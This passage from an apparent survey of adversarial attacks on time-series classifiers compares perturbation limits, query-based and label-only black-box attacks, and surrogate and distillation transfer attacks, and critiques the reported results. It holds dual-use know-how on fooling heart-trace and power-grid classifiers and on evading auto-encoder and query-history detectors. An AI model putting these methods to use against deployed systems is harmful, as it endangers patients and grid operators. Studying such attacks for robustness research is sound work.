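*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) later reported less favourable results for SFAttack. The attack fooled the classifier on 78.1 per cent of series in one synthetic dataset and 46.0 per cent in another, compared with 84.6 and 50.2 per cent for PGD. The gaps are modest next to a reported spread of about 4 points, but the results give no sign that SFAttack has a higher success rate.

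Whether smooth or rapid changes are more visible probably depends on the series. A ripple stands out on a clean bone outline but is hard to see in a noisy voltage trace. Li and colleagues studied which changes most affect the classifier, using autocorrelation, the resemblance between a series and a copy of itself shifted by τ points. Small values of τ capture local detail, and large ones capture the overall shape. The researchers added a correlation term to an attack on the convolutional network InceptionTime. On each of 128 UCR datasets, they tried ten settings for which values of τ the term weighted most. The attack's success rate tended to fall as the weight moved towards large τ, and they concluded that the network relies more on local, rapid detail than on overall shape.

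They followed this up by adding a penalty on slow changes to SWAP, an attack that tries to promote the label with the second-highest probability. Against InceptionTime, the penalty left the success rate almost unchanged (73.6 per cent before, 73.8 after) but cut the average ℓ2 norm of successful changes from 1.060 to 0.740. Penalising the ℓ2 norm directly reduced it only to 0.935. On the other four networks, the penalty on slow changes also produced smaller changes than SWAP alone, with similar or slightly higher success rates.

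This shows that rapid changes can fool a classifier while staying small in ℓ2, but not that people overlook them. Rapid changes are also easier to disrupt. When Li and colleagues put a layer of Gaussian smoothing in front of ResNet18, the success rate of the frequency-based attack fell from 90.8 to 81.0 per cent, and a layer of random noise lowered it to 76.3. They also claim that models built to use global information resist attacks better, but the evidence is mixed. The same attack fooled TS2Vec, their example of such a model, more often than it fooled MACNN (65.3 against 59.4 per cent), although it needed larger changes.

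### Allowing for shifts in time

The late spike suggests measuring changes with dynamic time warping (DTW) instead of a norm. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, make this case. DTW fills in a table of costs,

C(i, j) = d(xᵢ, x′ⱼ) + min{C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1)},

where d is the difference between two points. The entry in the last corner is the total cost of the best alignment. For the late spike it is zero, because DTW matches the spike in one series with the spike in the other.

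Belkhouja and colleagues argue that an ℓ2 limit doesn't ensure that an altered series still belongs to its original class. In their experiments, some attacks changed a series by more than the ℓ2 distance between two series from different classes, so the altered series might really have belonged to the other class. They also plotted the series from one dataset so that distances on the page approximated distances between series, and the classes separated more cleanly under dynamic time warping (DTW) than under ℓ2.

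DTW is difficult to use inside an attack because the best alignment changes at every step, and recomputing it takes time proportional to the square of the series length. DTW-AR instead picks one alignment at random and keeps it. The distance along any fixed alignment is at least as large as the distance along the best one, so a series that stays within the limit on the fixed alignment also satisfies the DTW limit. Different random alignments produce different adversarial examples.

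Belkhouja and colleagues also prove that any series whose squared Euclidean distance from the original is at most δ has a DTW distance of at most δ, because matching points by position is one of the alignments DTW allows. The reverse does not hold, so a DTW limit of δ allows more series. They count this as an advantage, since their attack can find weaknesses that an ℓ2 search misses. But a higher success rate under DTW at the same δ could come from the larger set of allowed series alone.

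A change in timing isn't always small, either. Doctors diagnose some arrhythmias from the gaps between heartbeats, so an attack that stretches those gaps may change the correct diagnosis. In other data, timing may be more natural to alter. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) edits the timing of pen strokes, on the grounds that added perturbations don't suit every kind of series.

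### Staying close to the class

A change can be small and still carry a series away from everything else in its class. Wang and colleagues therefore measure where the altered series ends up. If a series x′ comes from class i and the classifier wrongly assigns it to class j, its Camouflage Coefficient is

(‖x′ − mᵢ‖ / dᵢ) / (‖x′ − mⱼ‖ / dⱼ).

Here mᵢ is the average of all the series in class i, and dᵢ is their average distance from it. Suppose x′ is 3 units from the average of its own class, whose members are on average 4 units away, and 6 units from the average of the other class, whose members are on average 5 units away. The coefficient is then (3/4)/(6/5), or about 0.63. When the coefficient is above 1, the altered series is relatively closer to the wrong class, so the classifier's answer is not very surprising.

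These are distances between raw series. TSFool, the attack built around the coefficient, does extract a simplified model from the recurrent network it attacks, but uses it to decide where to attack rather than to measure distance. It looks for series that the network mislabels and the simplified model labels correctly. It then takes a similar series that the network labels correctly, moves it towards the mislabelled one until it nearly reaches the decision boundary, and adds a little noise to push it across.

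The coefficient averaged 0.81 for TSFool, 0.99 for PGD and 1.08 for FGSM, but TSFool scored above 1 on two of the ten datasets. The success rates in the same comparison (87.8 per cent for TSFool, 76.8 for PGD) are hard to interpret, because TSFool was run on series selected by its own procedure, while the other methods were run on the whole test set. On each of the six two-class datasets, at least one of the other methods has a success rate exactly equal to the model's clean accuracy, such as 74 per cent on ECG200. We would expect this if the method flipped every label, which would also correct all the model's existing mistakes.

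Unlike most of this literature, the *TSFool* experiments included people. Sixty-five volunteers answered seven questions about whether a TSFool series fitted its original class or the wrong class better. They favoured the original class in five of the seven, and by 258 votes to 164 overall. They also judged that TSFool's series fitted the original class better than PGD's in all seven comparisons, by 396 votes to 45 overall. However, the study used ECG200, where TSFool had its best coefficient of the ten datasets. PGD's changes there were also about twice as large (9.2 against 4.4 per cent of the range), so we can't tell from the second vote whether the volunteers responded to the coefficient or just to the size of the change.

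The coefficient also relies on the class average being a sensible example of the class. If heartbeats start at different times in different recordings, averaging the recordings blurs the heartbeats together, and the result doesn't resemble any of the recordings.

### Letting a detector decide

Another option is to train a second network to spot altered series and require the attack to get past it. Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, call this network a discriminator. They first train it on heavily altered series, then weaken the attack by 20 per cent at a time and continue training, stopping once its accuracy no longer exceeds 90 per cent. The attack then follows the gradient of both networks:

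x ← x + ε · sign(∇[J(x, y) − α log D(x)]).

D(x) is the discriminator's estimated probability that someone has altered the series, and α sets how much weight the attack gives to avoiding detection. A second version combines the two terms with a harmonic mean.

The results below are averages over six UCR datasets and four networks. Efficiency is one minus the target's F1 score on altered series, and concealment is one minus the discriminator's F1 score. (F1 combines how many cases a model finds with how many of its positive answers are right.)

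| Attack | Efficiency | Concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary iFGSM | 0.861 | 0.239 |
| SGM | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| Concealed, weighted sum | 0.744 | 0.878 |
| Concealed, harmonic mean | 0.819 | 0.800 |

Concealment improves greatly, but the same discriminator both guides the attack and measures how well it is concealed. That discriminator was trained on ordinary attacks, not concealed ones, which a real defender could collect and use for retraining. Sokerin and colleagues also chose the settings for each attack using a score that combines the two columns. A fairer test would use a detector that was not involved in the attack.

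The method also did poorly with SimBA, so it has not yet helped attackers with the least access, who see only the target model's outputs. SimBA makes random changes and keeps those that help. Sokerin and colleagues suggest that these changes are too random for the discriminator to learn a pattern.

### Limits taken from the sensor's own noise

Engineers often know how noisy their instruments are, and they can use that noise level to set a less arbitrary limit on the size of a change. *Enhancing Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Power System Event Classifiers via Transferability* (Cheng, Yu and Follum, 2025) imposes three limits at once in its attacks on classifiers that identify power-grid faults. The classifiers use data from 40 phasor measurement units, sensors that report the grid's electrical state 30 times a second.

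The ℓ2 norm of the change may not exceed 40 on z-scored inputs. A 12-second recording contains 360 × 40 × 4 = 57,600 values, so an attacker who uses the whole limit and spreads the change evenly moves each value by only 40/√57,600, or a sixth of a standard deviation.

For the next limit, Cheng and colleagues run a median filter over the measurements, treat the result as the signal S and call the remainder noise, N. The signal-to-noise ratio is

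SNR = 20 · log₁₀(std(S) / std(N)),

in decibels, and an attack may change it by at most 1 dB. They chose this figure because the ratio naturally varies with a standard deviation of 1.6 dB in two years of data. If S stays the same, a drop of 1 dB means that the noise has grown by 12 per cent. An attacker who adds noise unrelated to what is already there can therefore make it about half as strong as the natural noise (√(1.12² − 1) ≈ 0.5).

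The final limit concerns the distribution of the noise. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two sets of samples differ. A permutation test checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. It pools the noise from before and after the attack, shuffles it, splits it again and recalculates the MMD many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the original one. Cheng and colleagues require p to be above 0.5, whereas a conventional test would count the noise as changed only if p were below 0.05. Their limit is strict, since about half of all comparisons between two samples of untouched noise would fail it.

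A gradual drift passes through the median filter and becomes part of S, so neither noise test is very sensitive to it and only the ℓ2 limit constrains it. The 1.6 dB figure may also be too loose. If much of that variation is between sensors, an operator who knows one sensor well could notice a smaller change.

In a similar example from a particle accelerator, crystal collimators steer stray particles out of the beam, and a classifier helps align the collimators using readings from beam-loss monitors. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) limits the change at each time step and in each channel according to realistic noise. The classifier reads the signal through a sliding window, so successive windows share most of their points and the attacker can't perturb each one independently. The attack therefore needs a single change that works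 across a run of windows, and the paper reports one, on a real recording, that changes the classifier's output from "channeling" to "partial well". This is a proof of concept on one trace, but the restriction is realistic for any continuously monitored signal.

### When nobody looks at the signal

Whether a change is visible matters much less if no person sees the data. Few people look at the accelerometer readings their smartwatch uses to detect walking, for example. *CatBack* (2025), a paper on attacks that corrupt a model's training using tabular data, separates imperceptibility, which concerns human observers and simple statistical checks, from stealthiness, which concerns detection more broadly, so a change that is obvious to a person can still get past every detector in use.

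In such a system, the limit is whatever the software would reject, such as negative power consumption or channels that contradict each other. The correct label must still stay the same. Where people do inspect the signal, a formula is a poor substitute for asking them. In tests on images, *SCOOTER* (2025) found that even the automatic measure that agreed best with people rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with their ratings. None of the alternatives has replaced the old definition. In August 2026, Baronov and colleagues still described adversarial examples as a search within distance ε of the original input.

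### How a loose budget inflates transfer

The choice of budget affects transfer attacks even more than white-box ones. The toy classifier gives the original series a score of 0.3, and the version with a constant of −0.1 gives it 0.4. An FGSM step lowers both scores by 4ε, so the altered series fools only the first classifier when ε = 0.08 but fools both when ε = 0.12. The larger budget alone makes the attack transfer. An attacker who works on a surrogate can't see the target's boundary, and to be safe usually has to change the series more than is needed to fool the surrogate.

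*TSFool* compares attacks with different budgets. Its transfer attack took series that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had altered using ResNet, with ε = 0.1, and tried them on recurrent networks. Its PGD attack had white-box access and ε = 0.3. The transferred changes averaged 7.7 per cent of the range and succeeded 19.5 per cent of the time (a figure that includes series the target already mislabelled), while PGD's changes averaged 22.7 per cent and succeeded 76.8 per cent of the time. The lack of access and the smaller budget must each account for some of that gap, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

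The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works. In the grid study, it transferred least in 18 of the 20 pairings of different networks. This fits the argument about overshooting. However, Cheng and colleagues state their three limits for the query attacks but not for the transfer results, so the sizes of the transferred changes are unknown.

A large enough disturbance will fool almost any classifier, so it would help to report transfer at several perturbation budgets and compare it with the effect of random changes of the same size. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* includes a random attack, which succeeded on only 1.4 and 2.7 per cent of series in its two synthetic datasets.

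## Attacks that query the target model

An attacker who can send series to the target model and see its outputs can often attack it without gradients, though the attack uses up queries. If the model returns scores, the attacker can change the input slightly and measure how much the scores change, but if it returns only a label, the attacker has to find where the label changes.

### Measuring slopes from scores

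Let r(x) be a quantity that the attacker can calculate from the scores and wants to raise or lower, such as the loss for some label. A finite difference estimates its slope at time point i:

gᵢ ≈ [r(x + σeᵢ) − r(x)] / σ.

Here eᵢ is 1 at point i and 0 everywhere else, and σ is a small step. A univariate series of T points takes T + 1 queries. A central difference compares x + σeᵢ with x − σeᵢ, which is usually more accurate but takes 2T queries.

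In the toy classifier, raising point 1 by 0.01 increases the probability of "walking" from 0.5744 to 0.5769. The loss for "walking" falls by 0.00424, so the estimated slope is −0.424, compared with a true slope of −0.426. Six queries are enough to estimate all five slopes, which give the same FGSM step as the white-box attack.

This works less well if the service rounds its probabilities to two decimals. The probability then appears to rise from 0.57 to 0.58, which makes the slope at point 1 look four times as steep as it is. Raising point 5 by 0.01 leaves the rounded probability at 0.57, so the slope there looks like zero, although it is just as steep as at point 1. With a step of 0.5, the estimates are −0.38 and 0.47, close to the true −0.43 and 0.43. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*,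 prove a bound on the total error with one term proportional to σ, which comes from the curvature of the function, and another proportional to 1/σ, which comes from errors in the returned values, so σ should be neither very large nor very small.

In *Query-Efficient and Imperceptible Attacks on Multivariate Time Series DNN Models*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2022) adapt ZOO, an image attack that estimates the slope for one input value at a time. On brain-wave, motion, speech and driving data, ZOO's usual step of 0.0001 often gave a slope of exactly zero, which they attribute to the network's activation functions being flat over part of their range. Their version starts with a step as large as 6 and shrinks it when the estimate is zero. With a limit of 2,000 queries, average success over ten pairs of dataset and model rose from 50 to 72 per cent. A step of 6 is too large to measure a local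 slope well, but it shows whether changing a point affects the model's output.

### Moving every point at once

One slope at a time is too slow for images. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a single gradient would take that many queries. The usual alternative moves all the values together in N random directions u₁, …, u_N and averages the results:

g ≈ (1/N) Σ [r(x + σuᵢ) − r(x − σuᵢ)] / (2σ) · uᵢ.

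The best-known versions differ mainly in how they choose the directions. Natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas and colleagues used to attack image classifiers, draws every entry of uᵢ from a normal distribution. SPSA sets each entry to +1 or −1 at random. AutoZOOM draws a random direction of length 1, so the estimate must be multiplied by the number of input values.

Ilyas and colleagues report that NES needs between a hundredth and a thousandth of the queries of earlier attacks that estimated gradients. Berahas and colleagues find that random directions need at least as many evaluations as there are input values to match the accuracy of one-at-a-time differences. These findings are compatible because a rough gradient estimate that points broadly the right way is enough for an attack, as long as the attacker has enough queries for many steps. The advantage of rough estimates matters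 less for time series, where one accurate gradient may take only a few hundred queries.

### The x₁·x₂ example

Ding and colleagues use the function r(x) = x₁·x₂ to argue that attackers of time-series classifiers need to estimate the gradient one value at a time. The gradient of r is (x₂, x₁), which is (3, 1) at the point x = (1, 3). If the attacker instead moves both values together along e = (1, −1), the slope is x₂ − x₁ = 2, so the estimated gradient is 2·(1, −1) = (2, −2). The second entry has the wrong sign, so an attacker who relied on this estimate would move x₂ the wrong way.

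Changing one value at a time gives the correct slopes. With x₂ held at 3, raising x₁ by σ raises the product by 3σ, so the slope for x₁ is exactly 3. With x₁ held at 1, the slope for x₂ is exactly 1.

The example is correct, but the error arises because one direction can't distinguish the effects of two values. The product has little to do with it, since the linear function 3x₁ + x₂ also has the gradient (3, 1), and the direction (1, −1) again gives the estimate (2, −2). Adding the direction (1, 1) gives a second estimate of (4, 4), and the average of the two is the true gradient, (3, 1).

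The error in the estimated gradient can be large when the series has many values and the attack samples few directions. The experiments below use series of 945 values and a population of 100 samples for each joint estimate. If these samples are 100 independent directions, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is typically about 1/√(1 + 945/100), or 0.31, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

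### The theorem behind BlackTreeS

Ding and colleagues back up the example with a theorem about an attacker who lowers r over I steps of size α, using joint estimates. With the constants worked out, it is

r(x_I) − r(x₀) ≤ 0.31α · Σ ( 0.61α(D + 4)G − ‖∇r(x_l)‖ ),

where the sum runs over the steps l = 0, …, I − 1, D is the number of input values, and G is the largest norm of the gradient. The left side is the change in r, which the attacker wants to be negative. The larger D and G are, the higher the bound, and once the right side is positive, the theorem no longer guarantees any progress.

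They infer that recurrent and attention models should be harder to attack than convolutional networks. Convolutional networks behave almost linearly, so their G should be small. Recurrent and attention models multiply variables together and apply functions such as tanh and softmax, which can produce very steep gradients.

The idea is plausible, but the theorem gives it limited support, because an attack can succeed even when the upper bound is high. The attacker also chooses α, and with D = 945, the first term in the brackets exceeds G only if α is above about 0.0017. Smaller steps would therefore help, though they would take more queries. The theorem describes G as the largest gradient norm, but its proof uses G as a limit on how quickly the gradient changes. The two differ for a steep linear model, whose gradient is large but never changes, so finite differences measure it exactly.

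The paper's own measurements don't show that gradients are harder to estimate on recurrent networks. Joint estimates were 75 to 76 per cent accurate at identifying the 50 most influential positions on all three classifiers tested. Their average error was largest on the convolutional network (0.891, against 0.138 on the bidirectional recurrent one), although the error partly depends on how large the gradients are. One-at-a-time estimates were 92 to 96 per cent accurate on all three.

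### Finding the points that matter

BlackTreeS changes only a few positions in a series, partly to save queries and partly to evade a detector. The detector is an auto-encoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild normal series, and it flags an input that differs too much from its rebuilt version. On UWave, Ding and colleagues found that a change must have an ℓ2 norm below 0.08 to evade detection. They say this allows a change of less than 0.0001 per position if the attacker changes every position, and 0.005 if the attacker changes one in 50. The figures should be about 0.0026 and 0.018, because the ℓ2 norm grows with the square root of the number of positions changed. Changing one position in 50 therefore allows each change to be about 7 times larger, rather than 50 times.

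To find the influential positions, the attack works from coarse to fine:

1. It divides the series into four regions.
2. It shifts each region by η, in all channels at once, and records how much r changes.
3. It keeps the K regions with the largest changes and divides each into four.
4. It repeats this until the regions are single time points.
5. It estimates the slopes at those points one value at a time and updates the series.

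If the label hasn't changed to the one the attacker wants, another round follows, up to a limit of 100 positions.

Each search takes on the order of K·B·log_B T queries, where B is the number of parts in each split. In the experiments K was 20, B was 4 and UWave series had 315 time points, which gives 20 × 4 × 4.15 = 332. A direct count gives at most 204, because the first levels have few regions. The first four levels take 4, 16, 64 and 80 tests, and regions that still contain two points take at most 40 more. Twenty points in three channels need another 60 queries for their slopes, and the unchanged series needs one, for a total of about 265. Testing every value separately would take 946 queries.

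Five rounds would therefore take about 1,300 queries, compared with 4,730 for five full gradients. A joint estimate from 100 samples needs even fewer queries per step, so BlackTreeS's extra queries are justified only if they produce better directions. It is unclear whether they do, because the appendix the paper cites for query counts doesn't give any.

Choosing the positions well helps. When Ding and colleagues picked the same number of positions at random, the average success rate fell from 57.5 to 27.5 per cent on UWave, from 70.3 to 50.3 per cent on a climate dataset and from 93.8 to 82.3 per cent on an eye dataset. The auto-encoder also detected the random versions more than twice as often on all three datasets.

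### The UWave results

The attacks in the table are targeted, and UWave has eight classes. DynamicConv is the attention model, and TCN is a second convolutional network. "Substitute" is the attack that uses a local copy of the target. "Detected" is the average share of altered series that the auto-encoder caught. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | BiRNN | LSTM | CNN | TCN | DynamicConv | Average success | Detected |
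|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (white-box) | 15.9 | 11.4 | 43.2 | 23.9 | 35.2 | 25.9 | 68.6 |
| PGD (white-box) | 22.7 | 21.6 | 58.0 | 47.7 | 58.0 | 41.6 | 59.8 |
| Substitute | 2.3 | 6.8 | 33.0 | 5.7 | 6.8 | 10.9 | 99.8 |
| NES | 1.1 | 5.7 | 17.1 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 6.8 | 100.0 |
| SPSA | 14.8 | 19.3 | 98.9 | 40.9 | 51.1 | 45.0 | 100.0 |
| AutoZOOM | 18.2 | 19.3 | 100.0 | 56.8 | 67.1 | 52.3 | 91.8 |
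| BlackTreeS | 26.1 | 27.3 | 100.0 | 60.2 | 73.9 | 57.5 | 14.3 |

BlackTreeS has the highest average success rate, but its lead over AutoZOOM is small. The test set has only 88 series, so each one changes a classifier's success rate by 1.1 percentage points. On the bidirectional recurrent network (BiRNN), BlackTreeS succeeded on 23 series and AutoZOOM on 16. Across all five classifiers, BlackTreeS succeeded in 253 of 440 attacks and AutoZOOM in 230.

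The gap in detection is much too large to be sampling error. But BlackTreeS, unlike the other query attacks, was built to make the sparse changes that this auto-encoder misses. A detector that looks for isolated jumps might well have caught more of these changes.

The white-box results are suspicious. PGD had the exact gradients and still succeeded less often than three of the query attacks. Two of them, AutoZOOM and BlackTreeS, beat it by 42 points on the CNN. An attacker who has the gradients can always ignore them and use a query attack instead, so the PGD baseline must have been weak. The paper doesn't say how many steps PGD ran. It is also unclear whether every attack kept to the same budget of ε = 0.3. As printed, the BlackTreeS algorithm limits each update rather than the total change, so several updates could push a point past ε. NES did far worse than SPSA, although the two differ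 mainly in their random directions, which suggests that the settings strongly affected the comparison.

The weak baselines FGSM and PGD don't have to estimate gradients, yet they also did much worse on the two recurrent networks than on the CNN. Poor gradient estimates therefore can't be the only reason these networks resisted the query attacks.

The substitute row is weak evidence against surrogate models in general. The 2.3 per cent on the BiRNN corresponds to only two series. The paper tests only one setup and doesn't describe the substitute's architecture or say how many answers it was trained on. The attacks were also targeted, and Ilyas and colleagues note that targeted examples are especially unreliable when transferred from a substitute to the real model.

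### Searching without slopes

Some attacks try a change and keep it if the scores improve, without estimating a gradient. SimBA, for example, tests one direction at a time from a fixed set. Differential evolution keeps a population of candidate changes. It adds the difference between two candidates to a third, then mixes the result with an existing candidate to make a new one, which replaces the existing candidate if it does better. TSadv, a 2022 attack on time series, uses differential evolution to change short stretches of a series.

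Simulated annealing works on a single candidate. The attack in *Score-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Using Simulated Annealing Classification* (Liu and Luo, 2024) starts by moving every point up or down by ε at random. At each step, it redraws the signs in one short stretch. It always accepts the new version if this lowers the margin, which is the true label's score minus the highest other score. If the margin rises by Δ, it accepts the new version with probability e^(−Δ/τ). The temperature τ starts at 100 and falls by 1 per cent per step, so the search becomes less likely to accept a given increase in the margin as it proceeds.

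The attack targeted InceptionTime. With ε = 0.05, it succeeded on 40.27 per cent of series in OSU Leaf, a set of leaf outlines. Successful attacks took a median of 187 queries and an average of 429. After 187 steps τ is still about 15, so the search accepts more than 99 per cent of steps that raise the margin by 0.1. Half of the successful attacks therefore finished while the search was little more than random trial and error.

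At ε = 0.15 the attack succeeded on almost every series in two of the four datasets, and more than half of the successes took four queries or fewer. Random noise of that size was apparently enough to fool the classifier. A comparison with pure random noise would have shown how much the search added.

Liu and Luo also compare their 100 per cent success on UWave with earlier attacks, but the figures for those attacks are the ones in the CNN column of the table above. The earlier attacks had to make the CNN output a chosen label, while Liu and Luo's attack could make InceptionTime output any wrong label.

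The same paper describes a defence that misleads attackers who rely on scores. It divides the margin into intervals of 0.05 and reverses the scale inside each one. A true margin of 0.54 is reported as about 0.51, and 0.51 as about 0.54, so an attacker making slow progress sees the margin move the wrong way. On OSU Leaf at ε = 0.05, this stopped 91.24 per cent of the attacks that had succeeded. The defence does little against examples that work on the first try, and Liu and Luo tested it only against their own attack. It also leaves the predicted label unchanged, so it would not affect an attack that uses only labels.

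### When only the label comes back

When the target model returns only labels, most small changes to the input don't change the output, so the attacker has to work near the decision boundary. One approach is to search for the direction in which the boundary is closest. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) takes this approach and restricts the search to a discrete set of directions.

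The toy series shows how such a search can work. Suppose the attacker starts by lowering all five points equally. The label changes to "resting" once they have moved by 0.3, and the attacker can find this distance by repeatedly halving the interval between a change that fails and one that works. Next, the attacker reverses the direction of one point at a time and checks the label at the current distance:

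- Reversing point 1 brings back "walking", so the attacker undoes it.
- Reversing point 2 keeps "resting", and another round of halving finds the boundary at 0.15.
- Reversing point 3 or point 4 brings back "walking".
- Reversing point 5 keeps "resting", and the boundary is now at 0.075.

This is the smallest ℓ∞ change that reaches the boundary, the same one the gradient gives. With six queries per round of halving, the search takes 23 queries, compared with six when the classifier returns probabilities.

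Ilyas and colleagues build a substitute for the missing score instead. They start with an image that already has the label they want, add random noise to many copies, and use the fraction that keep the label as the score. They then estimate the score's gradient with NES while moving the starting image towards the image under attack. Each score value takes a batch of queries, which helps explain the median of 2.7 million queries. *Hard-Label Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Deep Electrocardiogram Classifier* (Lam, Quan and colleagues, 2020) applies a label-only attack to a medical time-series classifier, which labels heart traces.

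### Query attacks in 2025 and 2026

Query attacks designed for time-series classifiers seem to be rare. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) runs ZOO and SimBA on large pretrained time-series models. It adapts SimBA to change single points, slow waves or wavelets, which are short waves confined to part of the series. *TSFAdv* (2026) adds information about sensitive frequencies to NES, but it attacks forecasting models, which predict future values rather than labels.

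Image researchers also still use the basic methods. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (November 2026) uses six such attacks, including NES and SimBA, to get information from the target.

### The price of not knowing the model

Ilyas and colleagues quote a price of $2.40 per thousand queries for an image service. At that price, the estimated 1,300 queries for BlackTreeS would cost about $3 per series, and the service's 2,500 free predictions would cover them. For short series, the price is therefore unlikely to stop an attacker who can get scores.

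Time may be a bigger obstacle. If a heart monitor accepts only live signals and labels one ten-second recording at a time, 1,300 queries take more than three and a half hours. The result applies only to that recording, so the attacker has to start again for the next one. Shen and colleagues shorten the search by first trying the positions that mattered in earlier successes.

The number and similarity of queries can also reveal an attack. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* (2026) warns that operators may notice heavy use and cut off access. Label-only attacks are the most exposed. On images, *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the strongest score-based attacks need dozens of queries and label-only attacks need thousands. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports up to tens of thousands for label-only attacks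 and notes that the queries are very similar to one another. A defender who records past queries can look for this similarity. Finite-difference attacks have the same weakness because they send hundreds of copies of a series that differ at a single point.

An attacker can save queries by doing part of the work on a surrogate model first. In an image experiment from *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), this cut the average number of queries for a label-only attack from 10,522 to 2,350.

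## Attacks through a surrogate model, and why they transfer

An attacker can compute adversarial examples without using the target model, by obtaining or training a surrogate and applying a white-box method such as FGSM or BIM to it. The attacker then gives the altered series to the target. This works only if the surrogate and the target are alike in certain ways, and much of the research is about which similarities matter.

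### The same data or the target's own answers

One option is to train the surrogate on labelled recordings, either the target's training data or similar data. The attacker needs no contact with the target, and the two models resemble each other only because they learned the same task. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) trained a target on 5,900 images of handwritten digits and a surrogate on a different 5,900, without querying the target for labels.

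The other option is distillation. The attacker sends recordings to the target and trains the surrogate, called the student, to reproduce the answers. The student can pick up the target's mistakes as well as its correct labels. The attacker doesn't need to know the true labels, which Karim and colleagues consider important for time series because labelling a heart trace takes expertise that labelling a photograph doesn't. Distillation needs only one query per training series, whereas a query attack may need hundreds for every series it alters.

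Engineers originally used distillation to compress large models, and they found that a student learns more from softened probabilities than from bare labels. The softening divides the raw scores z by a temperature τ before converting them:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

With two labels and raw scores of 5 and 0, τ = 1 gives probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007, while τ = 10 gives 0.62 and 0.38. The softer probabilities give the student more information about how close the two scores were. An attacker can't get this information from a target that returns only labels.

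### The distillation attack on time series

Karim and colleagues attacked two kinds of target on 42 UCR datasets: a nearest-neighbour classifier with DTW and an FCN. Their label-only attack has five steps:

1. They take the UCR test set, which the target did not train on, and split it into halves with the same mix of classes.
2. They send each series in one half to the target once and record the label.
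3. They train a student on those labels. The student is LeNet-5, a small network with two convolutional layers and three fully connected ones.
4. They train a second network, the generator, to alter series so that the student predicts a chosen label. The generator reads the series together with the gradient of the student's probability for that label.
5. They give the altered series to the target. A success is a series that the target labelled correctly before the change and wrongly after it.

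The generator minimises a sum of two distances,

β · distance(x′, x) + distance(s(x′), r(s(x))),

where s(x) is the student's list of probabilities. The function r raises the chosen label to 1.5 times the highest probability and rescales the list. If the student gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the attacker wants the third label, the generator aims for about 0.36, 0.10 and 0.54. This moves the chosen label to the top but keeps the order of the others, which should require a smaller change than pushing the label to 1. GENADA also trains a generator, but it does so through the target itself.

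There is also a "white-box" version, but the name is misleading for the nearest-neighbour classifier. That classifier has no gradients, so Karim and colleagues convert the distances to the nearest training series of each class into probabilities and train a student on them. The attacker therefore gets scores and, in this version, true labels too. Only the white-box attack on the FCN uses the target's own gradients instead of a student.

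Harford, Karim and Darabi (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series*, repeated the procedure on 18 datasets with 2 to 28 channels. Their nearest-neighbour classifier sums the DTW distances of the individual channels. The table gives total successes across all datasets in each study.

| Datasets | Target | Student trained on labels | Student trained on scores | Target's own gradients |
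|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 univariate | Nearest neighbour with DTW | about 6,500 | about 6,400 | none exist |
| 42 univariate | FCN | 4,274 | not tested | 12,550 |
| 18 multivariate | Nearest neighbour with DTW | 1,015 | 858 | none exist |
| 18 multivariate | FCN | 245 | not tested | 3,018 |

The attack can therefore succeed against a classifier that no gradient method can attack directly. Using scores instead of labels made no statistically significant difference in either study. On the FCN, attacking through a student instead of directly reduced the number of successes by about two thirds in the univariate study and by more than nine tenths in the multivariate one.

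Both papers contradict themselves on which target resists label-only attacks better. Each says in one place that these attacks find more adversarial examples on the FCN than on the nearest-neighbour classifier, and in another that they find the fewest on the FCN. The counts support the second claim.

These counts are hard to convert into success rates because the papers don't report how many series were attacked, and the description of the split doesn't make this clear. On ArticularyWordRecognition, for example, Harford and colleagues report 223 successes for the white-box attack on the FCN, but half of that test set is only 150 series. The generator also targets one fixed label, so series that already have that label are unlikely to count as successes. On Trace, three of the four univariate attacks had no successes when the target was class 1, while targeting class 2 produced between 1 and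 37 successes per attack.

The sizes of the changes also vary, because β discourages large changes but does not cap them. In the label-only attack on the univariate FCN, the median mean squared change across datasets is 0.12, which on a z-normalised series is typically about a third of a standard deviation per point. FGSM with ε = 0.1 has a mean squared change of 0.01. Neither paper compares these changes with random noise of the same size.

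In the multivariate study, the attacks through a student also made smaller changes to the FCN's inputs than the white-box attack did. On CharacterTrajectories, a set of pen movements, the white-box attack had 706 successes and the label-only attack had 9, but the label-only changes were about ten times smaller per point. The smaller changes must explain some of the gap, and poor students probably explain some of it too. AtrialFibrillation, for example, has only 15 test series, so its student learned from seven or eight of the target's answers. Neither paper reports how often a student agreed with its target, which would have helped to separate the two causes. The same question remains open for the substitute that failed against the targets of BlackTreeS.

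### Why a borrowed gradient works

Demontis and colleagues explain transfer by comparing the gradients of the two models. Let J be the target's loss and Ĵ the surrogate's. For a small change δ, the target's loss becomes approximately

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + δ · ∇J(x).

The attacker can't compute ∇J and uses ∇Ĵ instead. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best step against the surrogate is ε in the direction of ∇Ĵ, and it raises the target's loss by

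ε · ‖∇J‖₂ · cos θ,

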